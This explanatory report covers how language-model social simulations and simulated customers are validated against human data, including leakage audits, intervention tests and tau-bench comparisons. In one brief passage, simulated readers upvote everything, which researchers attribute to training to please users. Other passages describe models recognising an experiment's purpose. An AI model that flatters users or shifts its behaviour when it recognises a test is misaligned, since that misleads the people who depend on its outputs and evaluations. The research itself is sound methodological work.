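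Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may spoil other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In informal tests of this game in early 2024, most models' responses gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

Changing the names and wording may not be enough to disguise a scenario. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased or translated test questions can escape the usual filters and still inflate scores. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) add that models can infer a scenario even after researchers remove the identifying details.

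Disguising a familiar game works better when the disguise also changes the correct answer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes an ultimatum game in which refusing an offer pays 40 instead of nothing. A player who is offered 30 does better by refusing, so a model that still accepts may be following the familiar version of the game. Refusing shows that the model has taken account of the new rule, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a realistic simulation.

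### Models checked against other models

Some researchers compare their simulation with a theoretical model instead of human data, which makes validation circular. For example, a theory of friendship might be that newcomers choose friends in proportion to how many friends each person already has. If simulated newcomers do the same, the simulation matches the theory, but both may be wrong about people. Roboticists have a similar problem when they check one simulator against another. Language models add a further risk, because the agents may have been trained on text that describes the theory.

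A simple model is useful as a baseline. In the naming game, agents that follow a few fixed rules also reach consensus, so consensus alone is little evidence that language models behave like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports a median of 2,076 interactions for this minimal version, and the language models that converged were between 2 and 28 times as fast. Their speed could be better evidence if someone compared it with the speed of human groups under the same conditions. Taillandier and colleagues argue that in explanatory research generally, a generative simulation should explain more than minimal rules do without a language model.

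### The right ending by the wrong path

A simulation can reach the correct final state by an unrealistic route. *SLALOM* (Lee and Seering, 2026) calls such a simulation a "stopped clock", because a stopped clock still shows the right time twice a day. In the paper's example, abusive language on a platform falls by 20%. That could happen because people talked things through or because the platform silenced a minority, and comparing final figures would not show which.

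To address this, they compare how real and simulated teams change over a whole project. They used recordings of 15 four-person teams designing a product to track three measures from start to finish: how unequally people spoke, how much their ideas diverged, and how similar their language became. A simulated team should fall within two standard deviations of the human average at four phases of the project. They then score the fit with dynamic time warping, which finds the closest alignment of two sequences while keeping events in order. For example, daily complaints of 0, 4, 2, 0 in a real shop and 0, 0, 4, 2, 0 in a simulated one match perfectly, because the first real day can align with the first two simulated days.

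That flexibility suits conversations, which have no fixed pace. But it would hide an important error in a test of an AI system that has to react before complaints pile up.

Lee and Seering demonstrated the method only on three invented paths, whose mismatch scores were 0.049, 0.096 and 0.480. This shows how the scoring works but doesn't test whether it can identify bad simulations. A strict version that requires a simulation to pass every check could also reject good ones. Three measures at four phases make twelve checks, and if each check independently passes 95% of real teams, about 46% of real teams would fail at least one. The method also needs detailed human data over time, which Lee and Seering acknowledge is often scarce. Even when a simulation's path matches the human one, different mechanisms may have produced them.

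### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how often researchers guard against problems like these. It covers 576 simulation studies in which language models interact, drawn from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name comes from the initials of its six principles.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or characters | 85.4% |
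| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't identify the experiment from the instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data | 36.1% |

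The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough to judge. The audit found that 91.1% of studies violated at least one principle and only 14 (2.4%) met all six.

The figures for control are the least certain. Six language models judged whether instructions contained unnecessary steering, and the share of studies they cleared ranged from 28.0% to 73.1% depending on the model. Their agreement with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations was moderate (average kappa 0.49).

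The six models gave more consistent results on unawareness. Given only a study's instructions, they identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot, and the researchers conclude that the problem gets worse with more capable models. The pilot covered only 39 papers, which were chosen differently, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies. A model that can identify an experiment's purpose when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge while taking part.

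One proposed solution is to use models trained only on old texts, which can't describe experiments devised later. Such a model might suit a replication of a 1960s psychology study but would be a poor choice for simulating customers of an online shop.

### What happened when five studies were rerun

The researchers behind the audit also repeated five published simulations under stricter conditions.

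| Simulation | Original design | Stricter design | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Told agents to show confirmation bias | Removed that instruction | Share believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Gave agents a map of who liked whom | Agents had to infer it from discussion | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Passing on a message | Told agents to be as accurate as possible | Removed that instruction | Messages lost their meaning faster |
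| Following the crowd | Told agents how many peers chose each answer | Agents heard peers' views in discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Showed how many friends each agent had | Agents chose friends after talking to them | A few agents still had far more friends than most |

In the first and third simulations, a single sentence accounted for much of the published behaviour. Researchers who want to know what confirmation bias does to a population have to give it to the agents somehow, and the audit allows this as long as they don't then present the bias as a discovery.

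The second simulation is harder to interpret because the stricter design also gave agents less information. They may have formed fewer balanced groups because they misread who liked whom. A partial test counts against this explanation. Replacing the map with discussion had almost no effect by itself, while hiding the purpose of the experiment reduced the share of balanced groups by 26 points.

A chance baseline would also help. A group counts as balanced if all three are friends, if all three are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. If each of the three relationships were friendly or hostile at random, five of the eight possible combinations (62.5%) would be balanced, slightly more than the original simulation produced. If the software records each agent's feelings separately and the two agents in a pair must agree, the chance rate is only about 8%. Readers need to know which rate applies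 before they can interpret either 60.7% or 34.4%.

The fifth result survived, although the rerun had 300 agents instead of 2,500. The researchers chose the five studies because their code was available and each violated the principle on control or on unawareness, so four fifths of the field would not necessarily change in the same way. The reruns show that results depended on design choices, but without human data from matching situations, they can't show that the stricter versions are more realistic.

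### Simulated people who are too alike

A simulation can match the human average even if its simulated people hardly differ from one another. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with some evidence about real people. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked how much individuals varied. Seven of those nine found less variation than among humans, and none reported that the variation matched.

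Wu and colleagues attribute this to an "average persona". Training a model to predict text makes it favour common responses over rare ones, and giving agents different biographies doesn't guarantee that they will act differently. In one experiment, players had to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as human guesses did, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did.

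Too little variation among customers can reverse an outcome. Ten customers of the charger shop might each demand a refund once a certain number of others have done so. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first customer asks unprompted, the second follows, and soon all ten have asked. If five customers instead wait for four others and five wait for five others, the average is still 4.5, but nobody asks. An AI system that handled the second group without trouble could face a crisis with the first.

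Wu and colleagues advise researchers to make only qualitative claims about the group when their agents match the average but vary too little. This advice is too lenient for cases like the refunds, where the qualitative result itself changes. Wu and colleagues do recognise that questions about tipping points require more variety than most. Of the nine studies they placed in that class, four checked both averages and variation.

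### Adding and removing the supposed mechanism

Researchers can also run a simulation with and without the mechanism that supposedly causes the pattern. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this for segregation in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. Language models played the households on a block of 32 homes in mid-century America for twenty half-year periods. Each comparison used the same model, starting conditions and household profiles, except for one sentence added to every profile. One such sentence stated that the family expected neighbours like themselves to leave before long.

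They measured how much more often white households left than Black ones. Four of the sentences, each expressing a different mechanism, widened the gap:

| Mechanism added | White households leaving per period | Black households leaving per period | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Dislike of being in the minority | 11.2% | 5.2% | 6.0 |
| Prejudice against the other group | 12.7% | 5.9% | 6.8 |
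| Attraction to one's own group | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 |
| Expectation that others will leave | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |

Several mechanisms can fit the same pattern even within a single simulated world, a problem called underdetermination. The effects varied by roughly three to four points between versions of the setup, so a real gap of 5 points would fit any of the four mechanisms. Each would also pass a removal test, because deleting its sentence narrows the gap. The test shows that a mechanism matters in the simulation, but not which one operates in a real city.

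The mechanisms are easier to tell apart in other records from the same runs. Attraction to one's own group left the Black departure rate close to its original level, while prejudice raised it by 2.5 points. When households expected others to leave, departures came earlier, at period 7.1 on average instead of 10.6. Historical records of who moved and when could therefore provide evidence against some of the mechanisms.

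The logs can also show that a sentence didn't work as its author intended. Liu and colleagues added a sentence about how getting to know new neighbours improves a family's opinion of them. This effect should depend on contact, but households directed only 34% of their main actions towards neighbours, compared with 43% without the sentence. In a separate simulation of how cooperation spreads, some effects appeared in the first period, before agents had seen what anyone else did, so imitation could not have caused them.

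## Comparing responses to interventions with real experiments

A simulation can match its target system while nothing changes and still respond wrongly to a change. In the phone charger shop, records of sales at $20 couldn't show the buyers' price sensitivity, e. Cutting the price to $18 would help estimate it, because the simulation predicts about 59 sales a day if e is 1.5 and about 69 if it is 3. Such a test is also closer to the intended use, because an AI system that runs a shop constantly changes things.

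### Two copies of one world

To measure how a simulated world responds to an intervention, the validator saves its complete state, makes two copies and changes one thing, such as the price, in one of them. Both copies run with the same random draws, so the same customers arrive in the same order and any difference in sales comes from the change. The validator then compares this difference with the effect in a real experiment, ideally one that assigned the change at random to some customers, products or weeks.

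Sharing the random draws makes the estimate much more precise. The variance of the difference between two results A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

Suppose weekly sales vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20. The difference between two unrelated runs then has a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28. If shared draws produce a correlation of 0.9 between the copies, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √(800 − 720), or about 9, and the validator needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

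The random draws can stop matching between runs if a discount attracts an extra customer, who may use the number meant for the next customer. Designers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate stream of random numbers. Validators should also repeat the comparison from several saved states, since the effect of a discount may depend on how much stock the rivals have. A wide margin of error in the real experiment makes the test easier to pass.

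### From a search to the next search in MiniCorp

The makers of MiniCorp, the simulated e-commerce company, tested it in this way in October 2026. Its AI agents run a firm that competes with simulated sellers on an online marketplace. Zeng and colleagues did not write a rule that turns a price cut directly into sales. A decision has to work through a chain of steps:

1. Shoppers enter one of 1,000 search queries. Of these, 316 came from Amazon's autocomplete, and the designers built the rest from product attributes.
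2. The search engine removes irrelevant listings and ranks the others by past clicks, purchases and recent sales, along with relevance, price, quality, delivery and reviews. Sellers can also bid for four sponsored positions.
3. A shopper's chance of clicking depends on the listing's position and on its title, price and rating.
4. The chance of a purchase depends on how well the product meets the shopper's needs, and on the product page and reviews.
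5. Each sale adds to the listing's recent sales, which can raise its position in later searches.

The last step creates a loop, so a temporary change can have lasting effects. Rivals also adjust their prices and advertising in response to their own results. They trade for 26 simulated weeks before the AI firm enters the market, so that they already have sales histories when it arrives.

Zeng and colleagues tested this chain as a whole by changing prices, stock and advertising:

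| Change | Immediate response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | Elasticity of 2.9 | Not part of the test |
| Price 10% higher | Elasticity of 3.2 | Not part of the test |
| Price 20% lower for four weeks | 71% more units | 31% more in the next four weeks, then 11% more for six weeks |
| No stock for two weeks | No sales | 59% of the lost units came after restocking; sales still 36% lower in week 26 |
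| More advertising | 23–32% more units attributed to ads | Gain in unpaid sales grew from 0.5% to 5.8% |

Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price, ignoring the sign. With the usual midpoint formula, an elasticity of 2.9 means the 10% price cut raised sales by about 36%, and 3.2 means the 10% price increase reduced them by about 26%.

In the advertising test, 84% of the additional units sold were taken from competitors. Each extra advertising dollar returned only 53 cents in contribution (roughly, revenue minus the costs of the units sold) during the observation period. An AI agent that advertised heavily would look wasteful at that point, even if later sales that didn't come through ads eventually covered the cost. The length of the test can therefore affect which agent ranks higher. It also affects the stockout result, because sales had not recovered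 by week 26. A longer run would probably have shown more than 59% of the loss occurring after restocking.

### The evidence behind the four tests

Zeng and colleagues use a 2005 study of price elasticities by Bijmolt, Van Heerde and Pieters as their benchmark. They describe their simulated values as close to it, but they don't give the benchmark figure in their results. They treat numerical agreement as secondary because elasticities vary so much between products and markets.

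The evidence for the lasting effects concerns only their direction. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2006 study for the claim that stockouts can reduce future demand and a 2023 article on price experiments at Amazon for the claim that past demand can influence later traffic. They also cite Amazon's blog for sellers, which describes how sales and sponsored advertising affect a product's visibility in search. Amazon knows how its search engine works, but it also sells the advertising, and the blog offers advice rather than experimental results. It supports the idea that sales improve rankings, but it can't show that a four-week discount should still be raising sales ten weeks later.

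The designers also largely built in the direction of these effects. They made recent sales one of the ranking signals, so a discount was always likely to leave a listing higher than before. Zeng and colleagues say they did not calibrate the length, size or distribution of the later effects. These are therefore predictions, but nobody has yet compared them with measured values. The tests could reveal a broken causal link or an effect with the wrong sign, but they would not catch a feedback loop twice as strong as the real one.

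A discount can also push later sales below their normal level, because some customers stock up during the sale or buy something they would have bought next month anyway. Marketing researchers call this a post-promotion dip. In MiniCorp, the weekly number of searches doesn't depend on what any one seller does, so a discount can't use up later demand. The market, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, has no mechanism that would produce a dip. That may matter little for phone chargers, which few people stock up on, but more for coffee or batteries.

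The omission can change a decision. Suppose the charger shop normally sells 100 chargers a week at $20, each costing $10, and cuts the price to $16 for four weeks. If sales respond as they do in MiniCorp, the shop makes a profit of $1,026 a week during the discount instead of $1,000, then sells 190 extra chargers at full price over the following ten weeks, for a total gain of about $2,000. Suppose instead that the ranking benefit doesn't exist and that a quarter of the 284 extra discounted sales were purchases brought forward. The shop then loses 71 later sales, which would have earned $710 in profit. The promotion loses about $600 overall, so an AI agent that had learned to discount often would lose money.

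The advertising loop matters in the same way for one of MiniCorp's own experiments. Zeng and colleagues told the agents of one firm to tolerate early advertising losses and gave another firm no such guidance. The first firm spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks and made $1,913 in gross profit after advertising costs. The second spent about $50 and lost $7. A real market would produce a similar result only if early sales improved later rankings about as much as they do in MiniCorp, and the fidelity tests did not measure the size of that effect.

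All four fidelity results come from the default configuration. Zeng and colleagues say they have not yet tested independently initialised worlds. Each new world has its own randomly drawn hidden weights for price, quality and brand, and its own conversion multiplier for every pair of search query and product category. Running more copies from the same saved state can't show whether figures such as the 84% depend on those draws.

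### Knowing the result and acting it out

In many simulated worlds, language models play the people who respond to an intervention. Researchers can test these simulated people by putting them through an experiment already run on humans. They then compare the simulated and human average treatment effects, each of which is the average outcome with the intervention minus the average outcome without it.

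Zheng and colleagues, whose *Bias Cascade* covers 30 classic social experiments, used each of eight language models in two ways. First they described an experiment and asked the model which direction the effect would take. Then they had the model play all the participants and calculated the effect from what they did. The best model, GLM-5.3, did much better at predicting than at acting:

| GLM-5.3's task | Right direction | Opposite direction | Net score |
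|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect | 92.0% | 7.3% | 0.847 |
| Act out the experiment | 66.0% | 20.7% | 0.453 |

The other seven models also scored higher at predicting. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors. A model may understand a situation but act differently from a person, and interaction between agents can then enlarge the difference.

In one experiment that illustrates the first kind of error, twelve readers take turns voting on a comment about longer library hours, and the researchers vary whether it starts with a score of 0 or +1. The model correctly predicts that a higher starting score attracts more upvotes. But when it simulates the readers, all twelve upvote in both conditions, so the starting score has no effect. Zheng and colleagues suspect that training to please users is responsible.

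They use an invented game to show how interaction can produce an error that individual choices don't reveal. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and they win if their second choices match. The first player always repeats her first choice. If the second player can't see that choice, he repeats his own, and they win half the time. If he can see it, human players always win because he copies her, while model players always lose because he picks the opposite. In all these cases, each player picks 1 half the time in every round. A validator who checked only how often each player picks 1 would therefore find no difference between humans and models, although showing the choice raises the humans' win rate and lowers the models'.

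If the explanation is right, simulations should do worse when an intervention affects the outcome through more steps. Zheng and colleagues sorted the experiments into four levels by the length of this chain and found that longer chains were associated with worse results, though with large exceptions. The eight models' average net score was 0 on the library vote, which is at the shortest level. Every run had the right direction for an experiment on intermittent contact in group problem-solving, which is at the longest level. There were only 30 experiments, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

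Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before it acted raised its score from 0.453 to 0.520, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The right directions were attainable in these environments, since agents that followed fixed behavioural rules scored 0.853. But GLM-5.3 wrote those rules for the participants with full information about how the environments worked, so they may not resemble how people decide.

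The score for knowledge is less impressive than it looks. The expected effect is positive in 27 of the 30 experiments, so a predictor that always answered "positive" would score 0.80, and only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The experiments are also classics, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Any difference larger than 0.0000000001 counts as an effect, so a simulation in which the intervention does nothing can still get the direction right by chance.

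### Predicting hundreds of experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested predictions against a much larger collection of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers, then predicted each effect by comparing the average answers between conditions. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

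In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked for direct forecasts of the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

The revised version of the 70-experiment study appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, which is good evidence against simple recall. But the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects, by about a factor of two according to a commentary on the paper by Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at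 Queensland University of Technology.

Correlation ignores scale, so it can be high even when a simulation exaggerates the effects of interventions. That error matters when deciding whether an intervention is worth its cost. Suppose free delivery pays for itself if it raises orders by at least 5%, and simulated customers order 8% more. If the true increase is 4%, the shop loses money. Halving every prediction would help only if the simulation exaggerated the effect of the intervention being considered by a similar amount, and checking that requires real experiments with the same kind of intervention.

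A correlation pooled across many experiments can overstate how well a model ranks the interventions within one experiment. Suppose three messages about recycling have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and three about voting have effects of 11, 12 and 13. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first group and 13, 12 and 11 for the second gets both orders backwards. But the correlation across all six messages is 0.95, because the model correctly predicts larger effects for the voting messages. This may be one reason Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which typically test many interventions on the same outcome. The model they tested still predicted the megastudy results about as well as pooled expert forecasts did.

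Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life rather than what they answer in a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy for 276 experiments from the economics literature. Accuracy was particularly low for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Like the direction scores in *Bias Cascade*, this figure doesn't show how well the model estimates effect sizes. Many of the experiments were also famous enough that a language model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

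Predictions are less reliable when an effect depends on a second factor. *The AI interviewer* describes how Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted effect sizes. An apology that calms new customers but annoys loyal ones is an example of an interaction. A simulated help desk that gets the average effect right could still train an AI agent to apologise to everyone.

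### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A simulation can predict people's answers closely and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. Suppose real people support a policy at 60 points out of 100, and at 63 after reading a message. A simulation that gives 61 both times is never more than two points off, but it shows no effect. One that gives 50 and 53 estimates the three-point effect correctly, even though both answers are ten points too low.

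Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how often this matters. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. Three language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action from a profile of that person. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions trained on human data:

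| Average error, in percentage points | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effects of interventions | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. Across countries, errors on answers and errors on effects were only weakly correlated (0.10).

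Li and Ji then chose between prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a developer who didn't yet know the effects would. The prompt that gave the models examples from similar respondents had the lowest error on individual answers, but it increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error on effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from values to beliefs to norms, reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing by error on individual answers would not reliably have selected it.

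Part of the problem is that simulated people act on their opinions too consistently. Among real participants, belief in climate change and environmental action had a correlation of 0.11. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.39 using the basic prompt and 0.75 using the prompt about values. A message that persuades simulated people therefore tends to change their behaviour too, whereas real people often agree without changing what they do. The prompt about values produced more accurate effects despite its less realistic correlation, so the size of this flaw is a poor guide to which simulation to trust.

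The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and now old. Newer models may have smaller errors, but developers would have to measure the effects to find out. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship between the two kinds of accuracy in two further climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

These results are compatible with the high correlations in the American survey experiments. Those experiments mostly measured reactions to text, and a correlation can be high even when the predicted effects are the wrong size. Li and Ji measured the size of the error and included behaviour, where the errors were largest.

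### Digital twins of real respondents

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular person, built from their interviews, survey answers or past behaviour. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes the best-known example, in which Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced participants' answers to the US General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin with this score gets 68% of all answers right.

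The comparison with people's own consistency is fair, because no simulation should have to predict answers that people change at random. But matching people's survey answers doesn't show how the twin would respond to a price rise or a persuasive message. The respondents that Li and Ji simulated from personal profiles show how large the gap can be between matching people's answers and matching their responses to a change.

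A developer can measure a message's effect on a twin by showing it the message, then restoring the twin and withholding the message. Nobody can directly check an individual twin's response this way, because a real person can't both see and not see the message at the same time. Validators can randomly assign real people to see the message or not, then compare average effects for the whole group or for large subgroups. A claim that a twin shows how one particular customer would respond to an offer therefore needs stronger assumptions than a claim about the average customer.

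### Repairing simulated participants

Developers can train a model on the results of past experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human responses 36% better. This is a substantial improvement in realism, but Li and Ji's results are a reason to check separately how well the model predicts the effects of interventions.

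Developers can also add parts to the agents until known effects appear. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) starts with a game in which a bystander can pay to punish a selfish player. The basic agents punished every time. Giving the agents different personalities made their behavior more varied, and prompting them to consider what others were thinking made them trust punishers more, as people do. In a second game, about gossip and exclusion from a group, this design reproduced only three of six known effects, so the researchers added a prompt about long-term strategy.

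By then Cross and colleagues had used the known effects to calibrate their agents, but they also used the finished agents to make new predictions. For example, 64.8% of agents punished selfish behaviour when others would find out, and 48.9% when nobody would. The researchers left testing these predictions on people to later studies. A similar drop in humans would be much better evidence for the design than matching the effects used to build it.

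Jessica Hullman (2025), a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues in a blog post that researchers who simulate a new situation still have to collect human data to find out whether the simulation is any good. She also criticises replications that count an effect as reproduced when its direction is right but its size is far off. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people.

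Researchers can run a small human experiment and use it to correct a large simulated one, a method known as prediction-powered inference. Suppose a discount message raises simulated spending by an average of $8 across a large set of customers. In a small randomised experiment, it raises real spending by an average of $4, while the simulation predicts $7 for the same customers. The simulation overestimates the effect by $3 in the small experiment, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 8 + (4 − 7), or $5. The small experiment has to use a random sample of the large set, or the correction may not apply to the rest.

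The number of real participants this saves depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If r is the correlation between real and simulated spending among customers in the same condition, the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction of about r², even with unlimited simulated customers. A correlation of 0.3 could save up to about 9% of the participants, and a correlation of 0.7 up to about half.

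## Replacing simulated users with real people

In many tests of AI agents, a language model plays the customer, and the most direct way to validate this simulator is to replace it with a person. The validator changes only the user and keeps the task, the agent and the scoring rule fixed. If the agent succeeds on 75% of tasks with the simulator and 65% with people, the ten-point difference is due to the change of user, apart from chance. Two groups of people wouldn't produce identical results either, so a careful validator recruits more than one group and measures how much their results differ. This shows how closely a good simulator should be expected to match people.

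### The tau-bench tasks

Two studies in 2026 applied this substitution test to tau-bench, which evaluates customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging a delivered item, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The user receives a written instruction with a goal and conditions, such as to exchange a keyboard only if a clicky one is in stock. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and must follow the company's policy. Software then scores the final state of the database and the content of the agent's replies.

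Real people can easily replace simulated customers because the scorer works the same way whoever typed the messages. Auditors have found faults in some tasks, and although these faults are present with both kinds of customer, they can still hide a difference between them. For example, a task that an agent can pass without saying anything will show no gap between simulated and real customers.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

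Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks with people playing the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants came in three separate batches, each covering every task once, for 495 conversations in total. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers, including four trained to imitate users or human conversation.

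The researchers compared four kinds of behaviour: communication style (such as length and politeness), how much information users gave and how early, how they expressed doubt or asked questions, and how they reacted when things went wrong. For each measure, agreement is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. Identical values score 100. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3%, so the score is about 48. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss a lack of variety among simulated customers.

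To compare outcomes, Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of tasks at level b) × |success with simulator at b − success with people at b|

Because the formula uses absolute differences, an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones. Participants also rated the agent in a survey, and the language models rated the same conversations. If MAE is the average absolute difference between the two sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the score for ratings is Eval = 100 × (1 − MAE). The User-Sim Index averages everything:

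USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 are the scores for the four kinds of behaviour. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
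| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| USI | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style and ratings make up about two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, and success rates only about 4%. Success rates matter most to someone who wants to know whether an agent's benchmark score would hold with people, but the index can hide differences in them. GPT-3.5-turbo has a slightly higher USI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62.1 against 60.3), although its calibration error is 0.339 and Claude's is 0.081, which is the same as the error between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the components separately.

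More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Specialised training has since helped. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 80.17 for a small model trained to simulate users, but on a version of the index that leaves out the ratings. On that version, people score 91.75 and DeepSeek-V3.1 would score about 76.4, calculated from its published component scores.

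### Polite customers and generous ratings

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, and many gave all their details at once. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

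People also complained more bluntly. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one participant kept repeating that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, simulating a user, apologised and suggested something else to do. The figures for reactions to errors are less certain than these examples suggest, because the software counted particular words in every message, not just those that followed a mistake. The lack of pushback also varies between models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulators with real conversations in which an assistant either challenged or endorsed the user's position. One GPT simulator varied its pushback between the two cases far less than people did, but another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to human behaviour.

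The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with all four specialised ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the specialised simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low success rate can therefore result from mistakes by the simulated customer. This complicates the claim in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that more realistic simulated users lower an assistant's apparent performance, because that claim is based on the same family of trained user models.

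Language models also rated how the conversation felt more favorably than participants did. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher by more than half the length of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Tau-bench's own scorer often disagreed with participants too. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the scorer marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Either can be wrong, since a customer may not notice a refund to the wrong card and the scorer can't measure how exhausting an agent was to deal with.

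Asking the simulator to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Politeness moved towards the human level, but expressions of doubt overshot it, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that simulators create an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. In the conclusion of the latest version, they write more cautiously that the differences in behaviour "can change how often the agent succeeds", and that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. The evidence fits the cautious wording better, because not every simulator inflated success and the study didn't isolate which behaviour made tasks easier.

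### Four countries and two American dialects

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and first varied only the simulator. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This range is much smaller than in OccuBench, where the simulator generates the whole environment, but it is large enough to reorder agents on a leaderboard if developers use different simulators.

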